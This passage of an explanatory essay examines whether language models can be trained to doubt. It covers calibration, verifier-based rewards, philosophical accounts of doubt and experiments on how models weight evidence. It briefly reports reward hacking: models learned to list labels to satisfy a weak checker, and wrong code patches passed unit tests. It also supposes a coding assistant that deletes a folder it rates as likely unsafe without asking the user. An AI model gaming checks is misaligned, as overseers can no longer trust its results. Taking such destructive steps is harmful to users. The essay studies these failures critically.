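# Training language models to doubt: verifier and calibration signals compared with built-in doubt markers

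## Confidence, calibration and verifiers: the background

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give wrong answers in the same tone as right ones. One proposed remedy is to build in a doubt marker, meaning a way to signal uncertainty. The marker can be a special token, a tag, a field for a confidence figure, or a prompt to reconsider the answer.

Suppose a user asks a model who composed the Violin Concerto No. 1. The model answers Tchaikovsky and adds "I may be mistaken". The user pastes in a reference note about Max Bruch's Violin Concerto No. 1 in G minor, and the model answers Tchaikovsky again. This example is adapted from *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026), where the model doesn't hedge and corrects its answer after reading the note. Failures to correct are still fairly common. When Ma and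 colleagues gave four small open models a note with supporting evidence, the models corrected on average between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers, and at most 17% on a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

Other work comes closer to showing models that admit doubt but keep their answer. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models on chains of rules about invented objects, so that memorised facts could not help. Several models correctly labelled a new fact as weakening a conclusion and then kept the conclusion. Google's Gemini 3 did not hedge at all in a well-known incident from November 2025. Without access to web search, it rejected the current date, and Storyboard18 reports that when the researcher Andrej Karpathy showed it news articles and screenshots, it dismissed them as fabrications.

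Making models more willing to change their answers would not solve this. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the four models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their correct answers when a user insisted on a wrong one without giving evidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found models that both clung to their first choice and gave too much weight to contrary advice. The aim is calibrated revision, in which a model changes its confidence by as much as the new evidence warrants, and changes its answer where needed.

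The thesis at issue is that a language model needs a training signal tied to a check if "I may be mistaken" is to carry information about its answer, and if the answer is to change when it should. The check can be on whether answers are correct or on whether confidence matches the rate of correct answers. On this view, a doubt marker alone produces neither effect. Different researchers defend different parts of this argument, and the whole is a reconstruction from their work.

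### How developers train a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) sets out this loop formally. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over a large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. This objective rewards predicting text well, whether or not the text is true.

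During pretraining, a model learns phrases of doubt as it learns any other phrases, from the way people use them in writing. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) examined several small models that had received no later training on human preferences. One of them, trained on classical Chinese, expressed uncertainty at a rate of 8.3% on familiar topics and 3.5% on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what we would expect if these expressions tracked its knowledge. GPT-2 XL, an English model from 2019, assigned markedly lower probabilities to invented history than to real history, but its use of "not sure" and "perhaps" did not rise significantly on unfamiliar questions. These models are weak by present standards, and the results show only that pretraining can leave expressions of doubt unconnected to what a model knows.

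The next stage is fine-tuning on human preferences. People compare answers and mark the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the reward model as an approximation with flaws that the language model can find. Because the reward model approximates human approval, a hedge earns reward if raters like hedges of that sort, whether or not the answer it accompanies is true.

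Models that write out long reasoning before they answer usually go through a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, trace its popularity to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and to a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a checking program gives each a reward *r* of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. The method then compares each answer with its group:

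advantage of an answer = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two answers out of eight are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with positive advantage and lowers it for the others. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

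A correctness-only reward gives 1 for a correct answer, even a lucky guess, and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Adding a hedge or a confidence percentage to an answer doesn't change the reward. A guess with a one in ten chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1, while abstaining earns 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) concludes that this reward encourages overconfident guessing.

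### Verifiers

The checking program in this last stage is a verifier, a procedure that judges whether an output is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists algebra software, proof checkers, unit tests, database lookups and the results of games as examples. A resolved forecast also counts, since the predicted event either happened or did not. For tasks without an exact check, developers ask another language model to judge the output, and *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives that judge a checklist so that it can award partial credit. The error rates in the table come from studies that Gupta and Joshi collected.

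| Verifier | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Whether the final answer matches a stored one | The reasoning behind the answer, and right answers in an unexpected form. Four set-ups of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites identical in value to the stored answer. |
| Unit tests | Whether a program gives the right output on chosen inputs | Faults that those inputs do not trigger. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from a standard coding benchmark, an attacker found a patch known to be wrong that passed. |
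| Proof checker | Whether a formal proof establishes its formal statement | Whether the formal statement expresses the problem that people had in mind |
| Resolved forecast, game result | What actually happened | Whether the reasoning was sound or the outcome was luck |
| Model judge | Open-ended answers, with or without a reference | Errors that the judge itself is prone to. On one maths set a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. |

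Many checks are one-sided. A failed test is evidence of an error, but a pass means only that none of the errors tested for turned up (*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, 2026). A judge's pass and fail are both weaker evidence than a test's, since judges can also reject valid solutions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) ranks judges below executable checks because a judge is a model that another model can game.

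The sources disagree about how safe exact checks are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that a deterministic verifier removes the problem of a flawed reward model, and that the only remaining danger is that incorrect answers pass. But that danger is large. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark whose checker looked only at the predicted labels. Models trained against it learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule behind them, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

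### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A verifier can mark a single answer right or wrong, but judging whether 70% confidence was appropriate requires verdicts on many answers.

If a model answers ten questions with a stated confidence of 70% in each answer and gets seven right, its confidence matches its accuracy. If it gets five right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. MIT EECS, in *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, describes a model that claims to be 95% sure but is right only half the time, and argues that this does more harm than a plain error because the user has no reason to seek a second opinion. Ten answers are far too few to measure calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated model would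 get exactly seven right only about 27% of the time.

Accuracy is the share of right answers, seven in ten in the good case. A model can have high accuracy and poor calibration, or the reverse. For example, a model that is right one time in ten and states 10% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated but of little use.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The model that writes 70% beside all ten answers has no discrimination, because its figures don't help a reader find the three errors. Suppose another model answers the same questions, also gets seven right, and writes 99% beside every right answer and 90% beside every wrong one. A reader could pick out every error, but the model is badly calibrated, because its average confidence is about 96% and its accuracy is 70%. Training can aim at both properties with a proper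 scoring rule, which is a score for probabilities whose expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one.

### Uncertainty from ignorance and uncertainty in the matter itself

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge that more information could supply, and aleatoric when it lies in the matter itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a fair coin as the example of the aleatoric kind, since no amount of training data would improve on a prediction of 50%. Research on language models usually counts ambiguous questions as aleatoric too. "Who won the championship in 2024?", an example from *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), has no single answer until someone names the sport. Once they do, whatever uncertainty remains is a matter of knowledge, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) accordingly treats the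 boundary as one that moves with the setting. The concerto question has the same defect, since Prokofiev and Shostakovich each wrote a Violin Concerto No. 1 as well. (Tchaikovsky wrote only one violin concerto, so his name is a poor answer on any reading.)

The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. An ambiguous question needs a request for clarification, and a gap in knowledge needs a search or a correction. A single next-token distribution does not show which kind is present. A model might put 50% on each of two continuations because the prompt concerns a coin toss, or because it asks in which of two towns a minor poet was born and the model does not know.

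*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* explains that separating the cases requires a distribution over the model's parameters, which in practice means several models that all fit the training data. Each model would put 50% on heads for the coin. For the poet, half the models might put nearly all their probability on one town, and the other half on the other town. The average is 50% both times, and the cases differ only in how much the models disagree, which one model's output cannot show.

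*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) offers another way to distinguish what a model doesn't know from what is random. Its method trains a model on pairs of expert answers to the same question and lets it see one answer while it predicts the other. Seeing one coin toss doesn't help the model predict the next, but seeing the poet's birthplace in one answer lets it predict the other. The improvement from this "cheating" therefore measures what the model did not know. This method also requires training data and an objective beyond ordinary next-token prediction.

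The wording of answers doesn't show the distinction either. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with its subject removed. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the stripped questions. They answered the rest and were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full versions. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the stripped questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to the full ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Across both versions, three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

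### Three readings of confidence

Researchers estimate a model's confidence from three sources. One is token probabilities, such as the average probability of the answer's tokens. These take almost no extra computation to obtain, but they mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about phrasing, because a model that strongly favors one answer may still spread its probability over many ways to word it.

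Agreement among repeated samples avoids part of that difficulty. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, groups the replies by meaning and measures how far they concentrate on one answer. If eight of ten replies name Bruch, the agreement is 80%, but a model that repeats the same error every time will score 100%. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the best-known version, semantic entropy, which counts two replies as the same if each implies the other.

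The third reading is stated confidence, a probability that the model writes with its answer to show how likely the answer is to be right. Verbal hedges are a coarser form of stated confidence. Because the model generates the probability as text, it need not match either of the other readings.

Damani and colleagues compared a model's stated confidence with the probabilities it assigned to its answer tokens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward based only on correctness, using questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and it reached 63.0% accuracy. Its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and differed from its accuracy by 37 points on average. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same scores. The token probabilities for the same answers scored 0.72 on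 separation, so they held information about the model's errors that its stated confidence lacked. But they were hardly better calibrated, with an average gap of 36 points. Damani and colleagues suggest this is because the model tends to commit to an answer in its written reasoning, which makes the tokens of the final answer close to certain.

A model can also sound less confident than the consistency of its answers suggests. In an example from *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 consistently chose the right answer across samples to a question about how to bring on a sneeze, but hedged it with phrases such as "not completely confident". Measures of confidence can also disagree during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) compared four common measures in short question-and-answer exchanges and found that they respond to different parts of the same user message, so a new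 piece of evidence can change one without changing another.

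## What would count as real doubt in a language model

Token probabilities, repeated samples and stated confidence can disagree about the same answer, so none of them settles whether a model doubts it. A definition has to start from what doubt is for. On the working definition adopted from here on, a model doubts its answer when its signal of uncertainty meets four conditions:

- Tracking: the signal is stronger where the model is more often wrong, and any probability it states matches how often it is right.
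- Response: when new evidence arrives, confidence changes by the amount that the evidence warrants.
- Action: the doubt changes what the model does. It might look something up, ask a question or decline to answer.
- Grounding: the signal depends on what the model knows about the question. It is not merely a phrase that the model has learned to attach to questions of a certain look.

### Meeting three conditions and failing one

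A model can fail on tracking alone. For example, one might answer questions about drug interactions and check a database whenever its confidence falls below 80%. Its confidence reflects how much it knows about the two drugs, but is always far too high. On one group of questions, it states 90% confidence and is right half the time. On one of these questions, it reads a report that is three times as likely to exist if its answer is wrong as if it is right. The model correctly divides its odds of being right by three, going from 9 to 1 down to 3 to 1, or 75%, and then checks the database. But the odds should have been even before the report, so its confidence should now be 25%.

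A model can have a well-founded probability and still respond badly to new evidence. Suppose a model reads the results of forty coin tosses, twenty of them heads, and gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads. This figure is sound, it comes from the results, and the model bets in line with it. But after one more head, the model raises the figure to 60%, when it should be about 51%.

A coding assistant can estimate its confidence well and still fail to act on it. Suppose it puts the chance that a folder is safe to delete at 40%, and 40% of the folders it rates that way are safe. It then finds a configuration file that refers to the folder, correctly lowers its estimate to 10%, and deletes the folder anyway, although it could have asked the user. In a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, however, a model may do best to keep an answer it is only 30% sure of. Doubt therefore needs to change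 what a model does only when the model's own confidence makes another option better.

Failures of grounding are the hardest to notice. Suppose a model has learned to write "60% sure" whenever a question mentions a date before 1800, and "95% sure" otherwise. On the test questions, it happens to be right 60% and 95% of the time. It has also learned to lower the figure by a fixed amount when a message begins "According to the encyclopaedia", and that amount happens to be correct for these questions. Finally, it has learned to run a search whenever the figure is below 80%. This model would pass every check on this test. But without the date in the wording, the figure jumps to 95% even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. If the date stays and training adds the missing facts, the model still writes 60%. Grounded confidence would change with the model's knowledge and stay the same when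 only the wording changed. The problem is that the wording triggers the phrase, not that the model learned it, since a model learns all its phrases.

### Peirce on professed doubt

The American philosopher Charles S. Peirce, in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), objected to Descartes's proposal that philosophy should begin by doubting everything. He argued that we start any inquiry with the beliefs we already have, and that a rule to doubt everything cannot remove them because it does not occur to us to question them. A person who follows the rule gives up beliefs in form only and is not satisfied until he has formally recovered them all. Peirce called this "a mere self-deception, and not real doubt". He accepted that people do come to doubt what they once believed, but held that they do so because they have a positive reason.

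A standing instruction that a model may be wrong is rather like Descartes's rule in that it applies equally to right and wrong answers. It therefore gives no reason to doubt any particular answer.

In 1877 Peirce described how doubt and belief differ in practice. A belief is a habit that guides what we do when the occasion arises. Doubt is an uneasy state that starts an inquiry, which stops once a belief has formed. Writing a proposition down as a question starts no inquiry, and he later called such doubts "paper" doubts. If a model writes "I may be mistaken" beside Tchaikovsky's name, but neither searches nor considers the note about Bruch, its doubt is a paper doubt.

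Peirce's contrast supports the conditions on action and grounding, but not the one on tracking. A person can doubt sincerely, investigate carefully and turn out to have been right all along. The end of doubt doesn't show that the belief is true either, since Peirce held that a firm belief satisfies us whether it is true or false. His remedy was a method of inquiry that lets something external, which our thinking cannot affect, settle opinion, and a verifier plays a similar role in training.

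### Self-doubt and reliability

A doctor diagnoses an embolism, and then someone points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. She should probably become less sure of the diagnosis, although she has learned nothing new about the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* uses this case, from the philosopher David Christensen, to introduce doubt about one's own ability to reach true beliefs. Philosophers disagree about how such doubt should affect the original belief.

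Some accounts of doubt treat beliefs like thermometer readings, which we trust only as far as we think the thermometer is reliable. In the simplest version, a person's confidence in her conclusion should equal the probability she would have given, before reaching it, to getting the answer right. For example, a doctor should be 70% confident in her diagnosis if doctors in her condition get such diagnoses right 70% of the time.

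Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz found a difficulty with this. Anton and Ana reason from the same evidence to opposite conclusions, and only Anton reasons correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right only 60% of the time. Under the simple rule, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion, so Anton gets no credit for reasoning better. Sliwa and Horowitz therefore attach the 60% to whichever conclusion the evidence supports, so Ana should be 60% confident in Anton's conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Ana cannot follow this advice, because she misread the evidence and cannot work out how she misread it from learning how reliable she is.

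Sherrilyn Roush's version uses a calibration curve, which gives, for each level of confidence *x*, the objective probability *y* that the belief is true when the person holds it with that confidence. Writing P for the person's confidence and PR for objective probability, her rule is:

P(*q* | P(*q*) = *x* and PR(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) = *y*) = *y*

Suppose the condition holds: confidence in *q* is *x*, and when it is *x* the objective probability of *q* is *y*. It follows that the objective probability of *q* is *y*. By David Lewis's Principal Principle, we should match our confidence to what we take the objective chances to be, so confidence in *q* should be *y*. If the doctor's diagnoses at 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, she should lower her confidence to 70%. Her reading of the evidence still counts, because it put her at 90% rather than 60%, where her confidence may be off by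 a different amount or in the other direction. If she is right 80% of the time when she feels 60% sure, she should become more confident.

The rival account treats the news about her sleep as higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about what her evidence supports. Christensen, Richard Feldman and Thomas Kelly have worked on this approach. Its standard example is a pilot at 10,500 feet who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach an airport fifty miles beyond the one she planned for. She then notices her altitude and remembers that lack of oxygen can impair people's judgement without their realising it. Her altitude suggests that her calculation may be wrong but, unlike a visible fuel leak, has no bearing on the fuel itself. Someone on the ground who did the same calculation from the same readings would have no reason to doubt it.

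Philosophers disagree about what the pilot should believe once the altitude counts as evidence. Feldman thinks she may either keep both her belief that she has enough fuel and her belief that her evidence supports it, or give up both. Kelly thinks the answer depends on how strong the evidence is at each level. Brian Weatherson and Allen Coates argue that if her sum was correct, she should keep believing that she has enough fuel even while she doubts that her evidence supports this, because a rule of reasoning still applies when someone has grounds to think she broke it. Horowitz replies that such a pilot would have to regard herself as lucky. The pilot could also cite her confidence as a reason to think the altitude misleading, and by repeating this she could build up a perfect record based only on that confidence. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that any fully general rule is possible, because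 it would have to cover how to reason well given evidence that one is reasoning badly.

The accounts disagree mainly about whether a person's confidence in a conclusion can rationally differ from her confidence in the reasoning behind it. Roush's rule allows a mismatch but requires the person to resolve it, while Weatherson and Coates would sometimes allow it to remain. The accounts also differ on how much the original evidence still counts. The simple thermometer rule ignores it, Sliwa and Horowitz defer to what it really supports, and Roush uses the person's own reading of it. On Roush's account, news about reliability can also raise confidence, whereas the dispute over the pilot is mostly about whether to maintain confidence or lower it.

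Roush's version is the easiest to apply to language models, because a developer can run a model on thousands of questions with an answer key and plot the curve. But good calibration isn't sufficient for tracking, which also requires discrimination. If a model states the same figure every time, its curve has a single point, and correcting that figure improves calibration but adds no discrimination.

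The argument from Weatherson and Coates does little to defend models that admit doubt and carry on, because it concerns evidence about the thinker. In the tests by Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, the facts that models acknowledged and then disregarded were about the subject matter, such as the fuel leak.

### What a belief predicts and how much evidence it is worth

The condition on response needs a measure of "the right amount", and coin tosses provide one. Take an observer who begins by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss should be:

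(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

It is as if the observer had already seen one head and one tail before the first toss. Two observers with very different amounts of evidence can then make the same prediction and revise it differently:

| Evidence so far | Prediction now | Prediction after one more head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 tosses | (1 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.5 | (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.6 |
| 20 heads in 40 tosses | (20 + 1) / (40 + 2) = 0.5 | (21 + 1) / (41 + 2) ≈ 0.512 |

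In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the content of a belief, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which measures how strongly the belief counts against fresh evidence, expressed as a number of observations. An ideal observer who has seen 2 tosses holds a belief with a weight of 2, and one who has seen 40 tosses holds a belief with a weight of 40. Peirce made a similar point in 1878 about drawing beans from a bag, arguing that the proper state of belief takes two numbers, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it. Almeida and Casals (2026) explain in *From Doyle to AGM* that classical theories of belief revision similarly require some ordering of preference among beliefs in addition to the beliefs themselves.

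### Nine models and the same 64 tosses

Li and colleagues tested whether language models give beliefs the weight that the evidence warrants. They used nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 8 to 397 billion parameters. They ran six on their own machines, where they could read token probabilities and alter activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For the three largest, they had only sampled answers, so they used those models only in text-based tests.

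The researchers set up beliefs about a coin in six ways. In most tests, they then added the same sixteen new tosses, either 25% or 75% heads, and asked for a new estimate. They asked for either the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses or the probability of heads on the next toss. An ideal observer would give equivalent answers to both questions.

| Route | What the researchers did | Weight for an ideal observer | What they found |
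|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Listed the outcomes in order | The number of outcomes | 64 outcomes counted as 20 to 53 |
| Summary | Stated how many heads and tails there were | The number of tosses | 64 tosses counted as 9 to 151 |
| Reported rate | Quoted a source's estimate and the source's past accuracy | Depends on the source, and falls away if the tosses contradict it | Asked about a hundred tosses, Llama-3.1-8B did not revise it at all. Asked about the next toss, it treated the rate as worth 54 observations. |
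| Instruction | Told the model to assume a given probability | Unlimited | None of the six local models revised it when asked about a hundred tosses, but four did when asked about the next toss |
| Steering | Added to the activations a pattern that distinguishes records with many heads from records with few | The same as the record it imitates | Two models lost most of the effect after sixteen tosses, and a third kept it |
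| Transplant | Copied activations from the end of a 64-toss record into an 8-toss record | 64 | In Qwen3.8-27B the short record counted as about 2 observations, as before, against 21 for the long one |

To calculate the weights, they compared two slopes. One, *a*, measures how strongly the final estimate still depends on the old proportion of heads. The other, *S*, measures how strongly it depends on the proportion among the *m* new tosses. The weight is then:

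*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, *a* is 64/82, or about 0.78, and *S* is 16/82, or about 0.20. The formula gives 16 × 64/16 = 64, which matches the number of old tosses. In the three largest models, when the question was about the next toss, *a* was between 0.50 and 0.65 and *S* between 0.32 and 0.38. These models gave too little weight to the old evidence and too much to the new, so the 64 old tosses counted as only 21 to 32.

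Li and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that doesn't use slopes. They picked pairs in which a record and a summary of 64 tosses had produced estimates within two percentage points of each other, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six local models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. Only Qwen3-32B moved both estimates by the correct amount, but it gave the summary about five times the weight of the record when asked the question about a hundred tosses.

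Larger models were no more accurate. On average, the weights were off by a factor of 2.1 in models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and by 2.5 in models with 122 billion or more. The kind of error changed with size. The three smallest models hardly distinguished a summary of 8 tosses from a summary of 64. Two larger models did distinguish them, but when asked the question about a hundred tosses, one gave 64 stated tosses the weight of 128 and the other gave them the weight of 151.

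Steering can change a model's predictions as much as real evidence does, but the change may not last as well when new evidence arrives. In the two models with 8 billion parameters, the added pattern shifted the predictions by about as much as a real difference in the record would. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of that shift was left in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B, while real records kept 42% and 43% of theirs. Distance alone doesn't explain the loss, because the pattern survived a passage of the same length about a town library. A researcher could not have told from the first prediction that the shift was so fragile. Qwen3.8-27B, however, kept the shift at least as well as it kept the effect of a real record.

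### Why writing out the counts helps

Li and colleagues suggest that these models keep no count of the evidence behind a belief, and instead recover its weight by rereading the text each time they answer. To test this, they gave Llama-3.1-8B a record of 64 outcomes and hid the first 48 from everything after the record. The model still processed the last 16 outcomes with the first 48 in view, so a stored total could have survived. But the record kept only 34% of its influence on the prediction and 29% of its weight. This result is consistent with their explanation but does not directly test for a separate store of weight.

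When three of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, 64 observations counted as 58 to 67, whether they came as a record or as a summary. When the same models answered directly, the 64 observations counted as 17 to 30 in a record and 16 to 107 in a summary. In almost all cases, the reasoning stated the old counts, added the new ones and computed one proportion from the total. The answers depended on these written counts even when the counts were wrong. When Qwen3.8-27B made a miscount that would change the answer, its answer followed the miscount in 179 of 183 cases.

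Sometimes a model has only a reported rate instead of a count, and it has to judge how far to trust the source. The three reasoning models used different rules for this. Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the source and went by the tosses. Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right. Qwen3.5-122B often averaged the source's report and the tosses, weighting them by the source's past accuracy. The note about Bruch's concerto and most of what users paste into a conversation are also evidence whose source the model has to judge.

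The researchers also tested three proprietary models using their ordinary replies. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave 64 observations a weight of 58 to 66, whether they saw the record or the summary. GPT-6 Sol gave the record a weight of 67 to 72 and the summary only 39 to 49. Not every model has the fault, then, but these results do not show where the correct weight comes from. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning cannot be switched off, reasoned on 98% of the prompts, and the researchers could not see what computation preceded any of the models' answers.

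### Correct confidence now, wrong revision later

Suppose a model has correctly put the chance of heads at 50% after 32 heads in 64 tosses, and the next 16 tosses bring 12 heads. By the formula above, its estimate should rise to about 55%. If it treated the 64 tosses as 9, the lowest value for a summary, its estimate would rise to about 65%, and if it treated them as 151, the highest, to only about 52%. The first prediction is 50% in all three cases, so any score for it would be the same. A developer who checks only that prediction therefore hasn't tested whether the model will revise it correctly, as the condition on response requires.

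Li and colleagues studied only beliefs about coins that came from the prompt or from altered activations, not beliefs that a model acquires through fine-tuning. To test those, they propose fine-tuning two models until they make the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability, then checking whether both revise it alike under contrary evidence. Whatever that test finds, a single prediction does not determine how a model will respond to the next observation. The coin results do not show how often training produces confidence that responds wrongly to new evidence.

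### Whether real doubt has to be felt

Someone may object that the word "real" implies consciousness. Doubt in people is partly a feeling, and Peirce in 1877 described it as an uneasy sensation that also prompts action. A program that met all four conditions might only behave as if it doubted.

The definition is functional, meaning that it specifies what the signal must depend on and what it must cause. A model could meet it with or without conscious experience. A conscious being would fail it if it felt uneasy about right answers and sure of wrong ones. Readers who reserve "doubt" for conscious states can substitute "error-tracking uncertainty" without changing any of the tests.

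Feelings would be a poor test of doubt even in people. A pilot who is short of oxygen rarely notices at first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions research in which eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident, especially when they saw the event under stress, so their certainty is sincere but weak evidence that they are right. In 1868 Peirce denied that we have any power of introspection and held that a claim about what happens within us is a hypothesis to explain outward facts. Whether or not he was right about people, his view is a sensible working rule for language models, because they learn to describe themselves from the same kinds of training that teach them everything else they write.

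Li and colleagues separate three ways to identify an internal state without appealing to experience: by what the model reports, by what it does next and how it revises, and by access, meaning whether it can predict its own revisions better than an observer who sees only the text. The first two gave different results in their smaller models. A reported rate changed the models' estimates but hardly changed the outcomes that Llama-3.1-8B predicted next, while a record of tosses did nearly the reverse. They leave open whether a model can predict its own revisions better than the observer. A model that could would have a useful kind of self-knowledge, but this would not settle whether it has experiences.

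## Why a doubt marker alone would not produce calibrated revision

A model can state the right probability and still revise it by the wrong amount, as the coin experiments showed. A doubt marker faces an earlier difficulty too, because it may not appear beside the answers that are wrong. The case against relying on markers puts the two difficulties together:

1. A marker has no meaning until training ties its use to something.
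2. Ordinary post-training, the training that follows pretraining, does not tie it to being wrong.
3. Even a marker that tracked errors accurately need not cause a revision.
4. So adding a marker does not by itself produce calibrated revision.

Calibrated revision requires both accurate confidence and the right response to evidence. Premises 1 and 2 are reasons to expect a marker to be inaccurate, and under premise 3 even an accurate marker would not be enough. Anyone defending markers therefore has to answer both objections. The conclusion is only that a developer can't rely on a marker, though one might still work.

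### New tokens and familiar words

A developer could add two new tokens to a model's vocabulary and label them "sure" and "unsure". Each would start as a list of numbers that the model hasn't been trained to use, so swapping the labels wouldn't change the model's behaviour. Only training can make the model produce one of them more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

Ordinary words are different because pretraining has already tied them to how people use them, and a prompt can draw on this. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 early models on 1,032 questions that have no definite answer, such as whether we are alone in the universe, and 2,337 answerable ones. Models were scored on whether they expressed uncertainty about the right questions. Adding instructions and examples to the prompt improved the score of davinci, a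 GPT-3 model, by 28%.

Premise 1 is therefore true of words as well, but it rules out little, since words already have a meaning. That meaning may not be the one we need. A question about alien life looks unanswerable to anyone who has read how people discuss the subject. But a question about a minor poet's birthplace looks like any other birthplace question, so a model needs some indication of its own ignorance to doubt the answer.

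### The incentive to guess

A correctness-only reward gives credit for lucky guesses but never for abstentions, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever it has any chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response to a question marked only right or wrong, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer key. A blind guess at a birthday, for example, has an expected reward of 1/365, or about 0.003. When the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

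Small gains from guessing add up over a test. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one in ten chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 64 on average but gives 36 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest that an abstention may score below a fair answer containing a falsehood. Even with access to a search engine, guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails to settle the question.

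The same thing happens at the level of single answers in the group method used to train reasoning models. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard question: one lucky guess, three wrong guesses and four abstentions. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. The lucky guess gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the other seven answers gets about −0.38. Training therefore makes the abstentions and the wrong guesses less likely by the same rule. If no guess succeeds, all the advantages are zero, so abstaining gains nothing on a hopeless question either.

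### A figure that leaves the reward unchanged

A correctness-only reward also ignores any confidence figure beside the answer. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average whether the model writes 30% or 99% beside it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) expresses this as a penalty for miscalibration that is always zero, and concludes that the reward is biased towards neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' finding that such a reward encourages overconfident guessing, because the reward favours a guess over an abstention regardless of the confidence figure beside the guess.

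Training a model to improve its answers may also change its stated confidence as a side effect. If the reward does not depend on how accurate that confidence is, nothing in it corrects the change. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, and it ended up badly calibrated.

Premise 2 has an exception, because a marker that comes before the final answer can affect whether the answer is right. Suppose half of a model's drafts are right, and writing "wait" leads it to correct 30% of its wrong drafts but spoil 5% of its right ones. Its accuracy, and so its average reward, rises from 0.5 to 0.625. Training would then favour "wait", especially on questions where rechecking helps most, and this would tie the word to errors to some extent. That tie comes from a reward based on checking the answers, so the exception narrows premise 2 without showing that a marker works on its own.

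### What raters and reward models prefer

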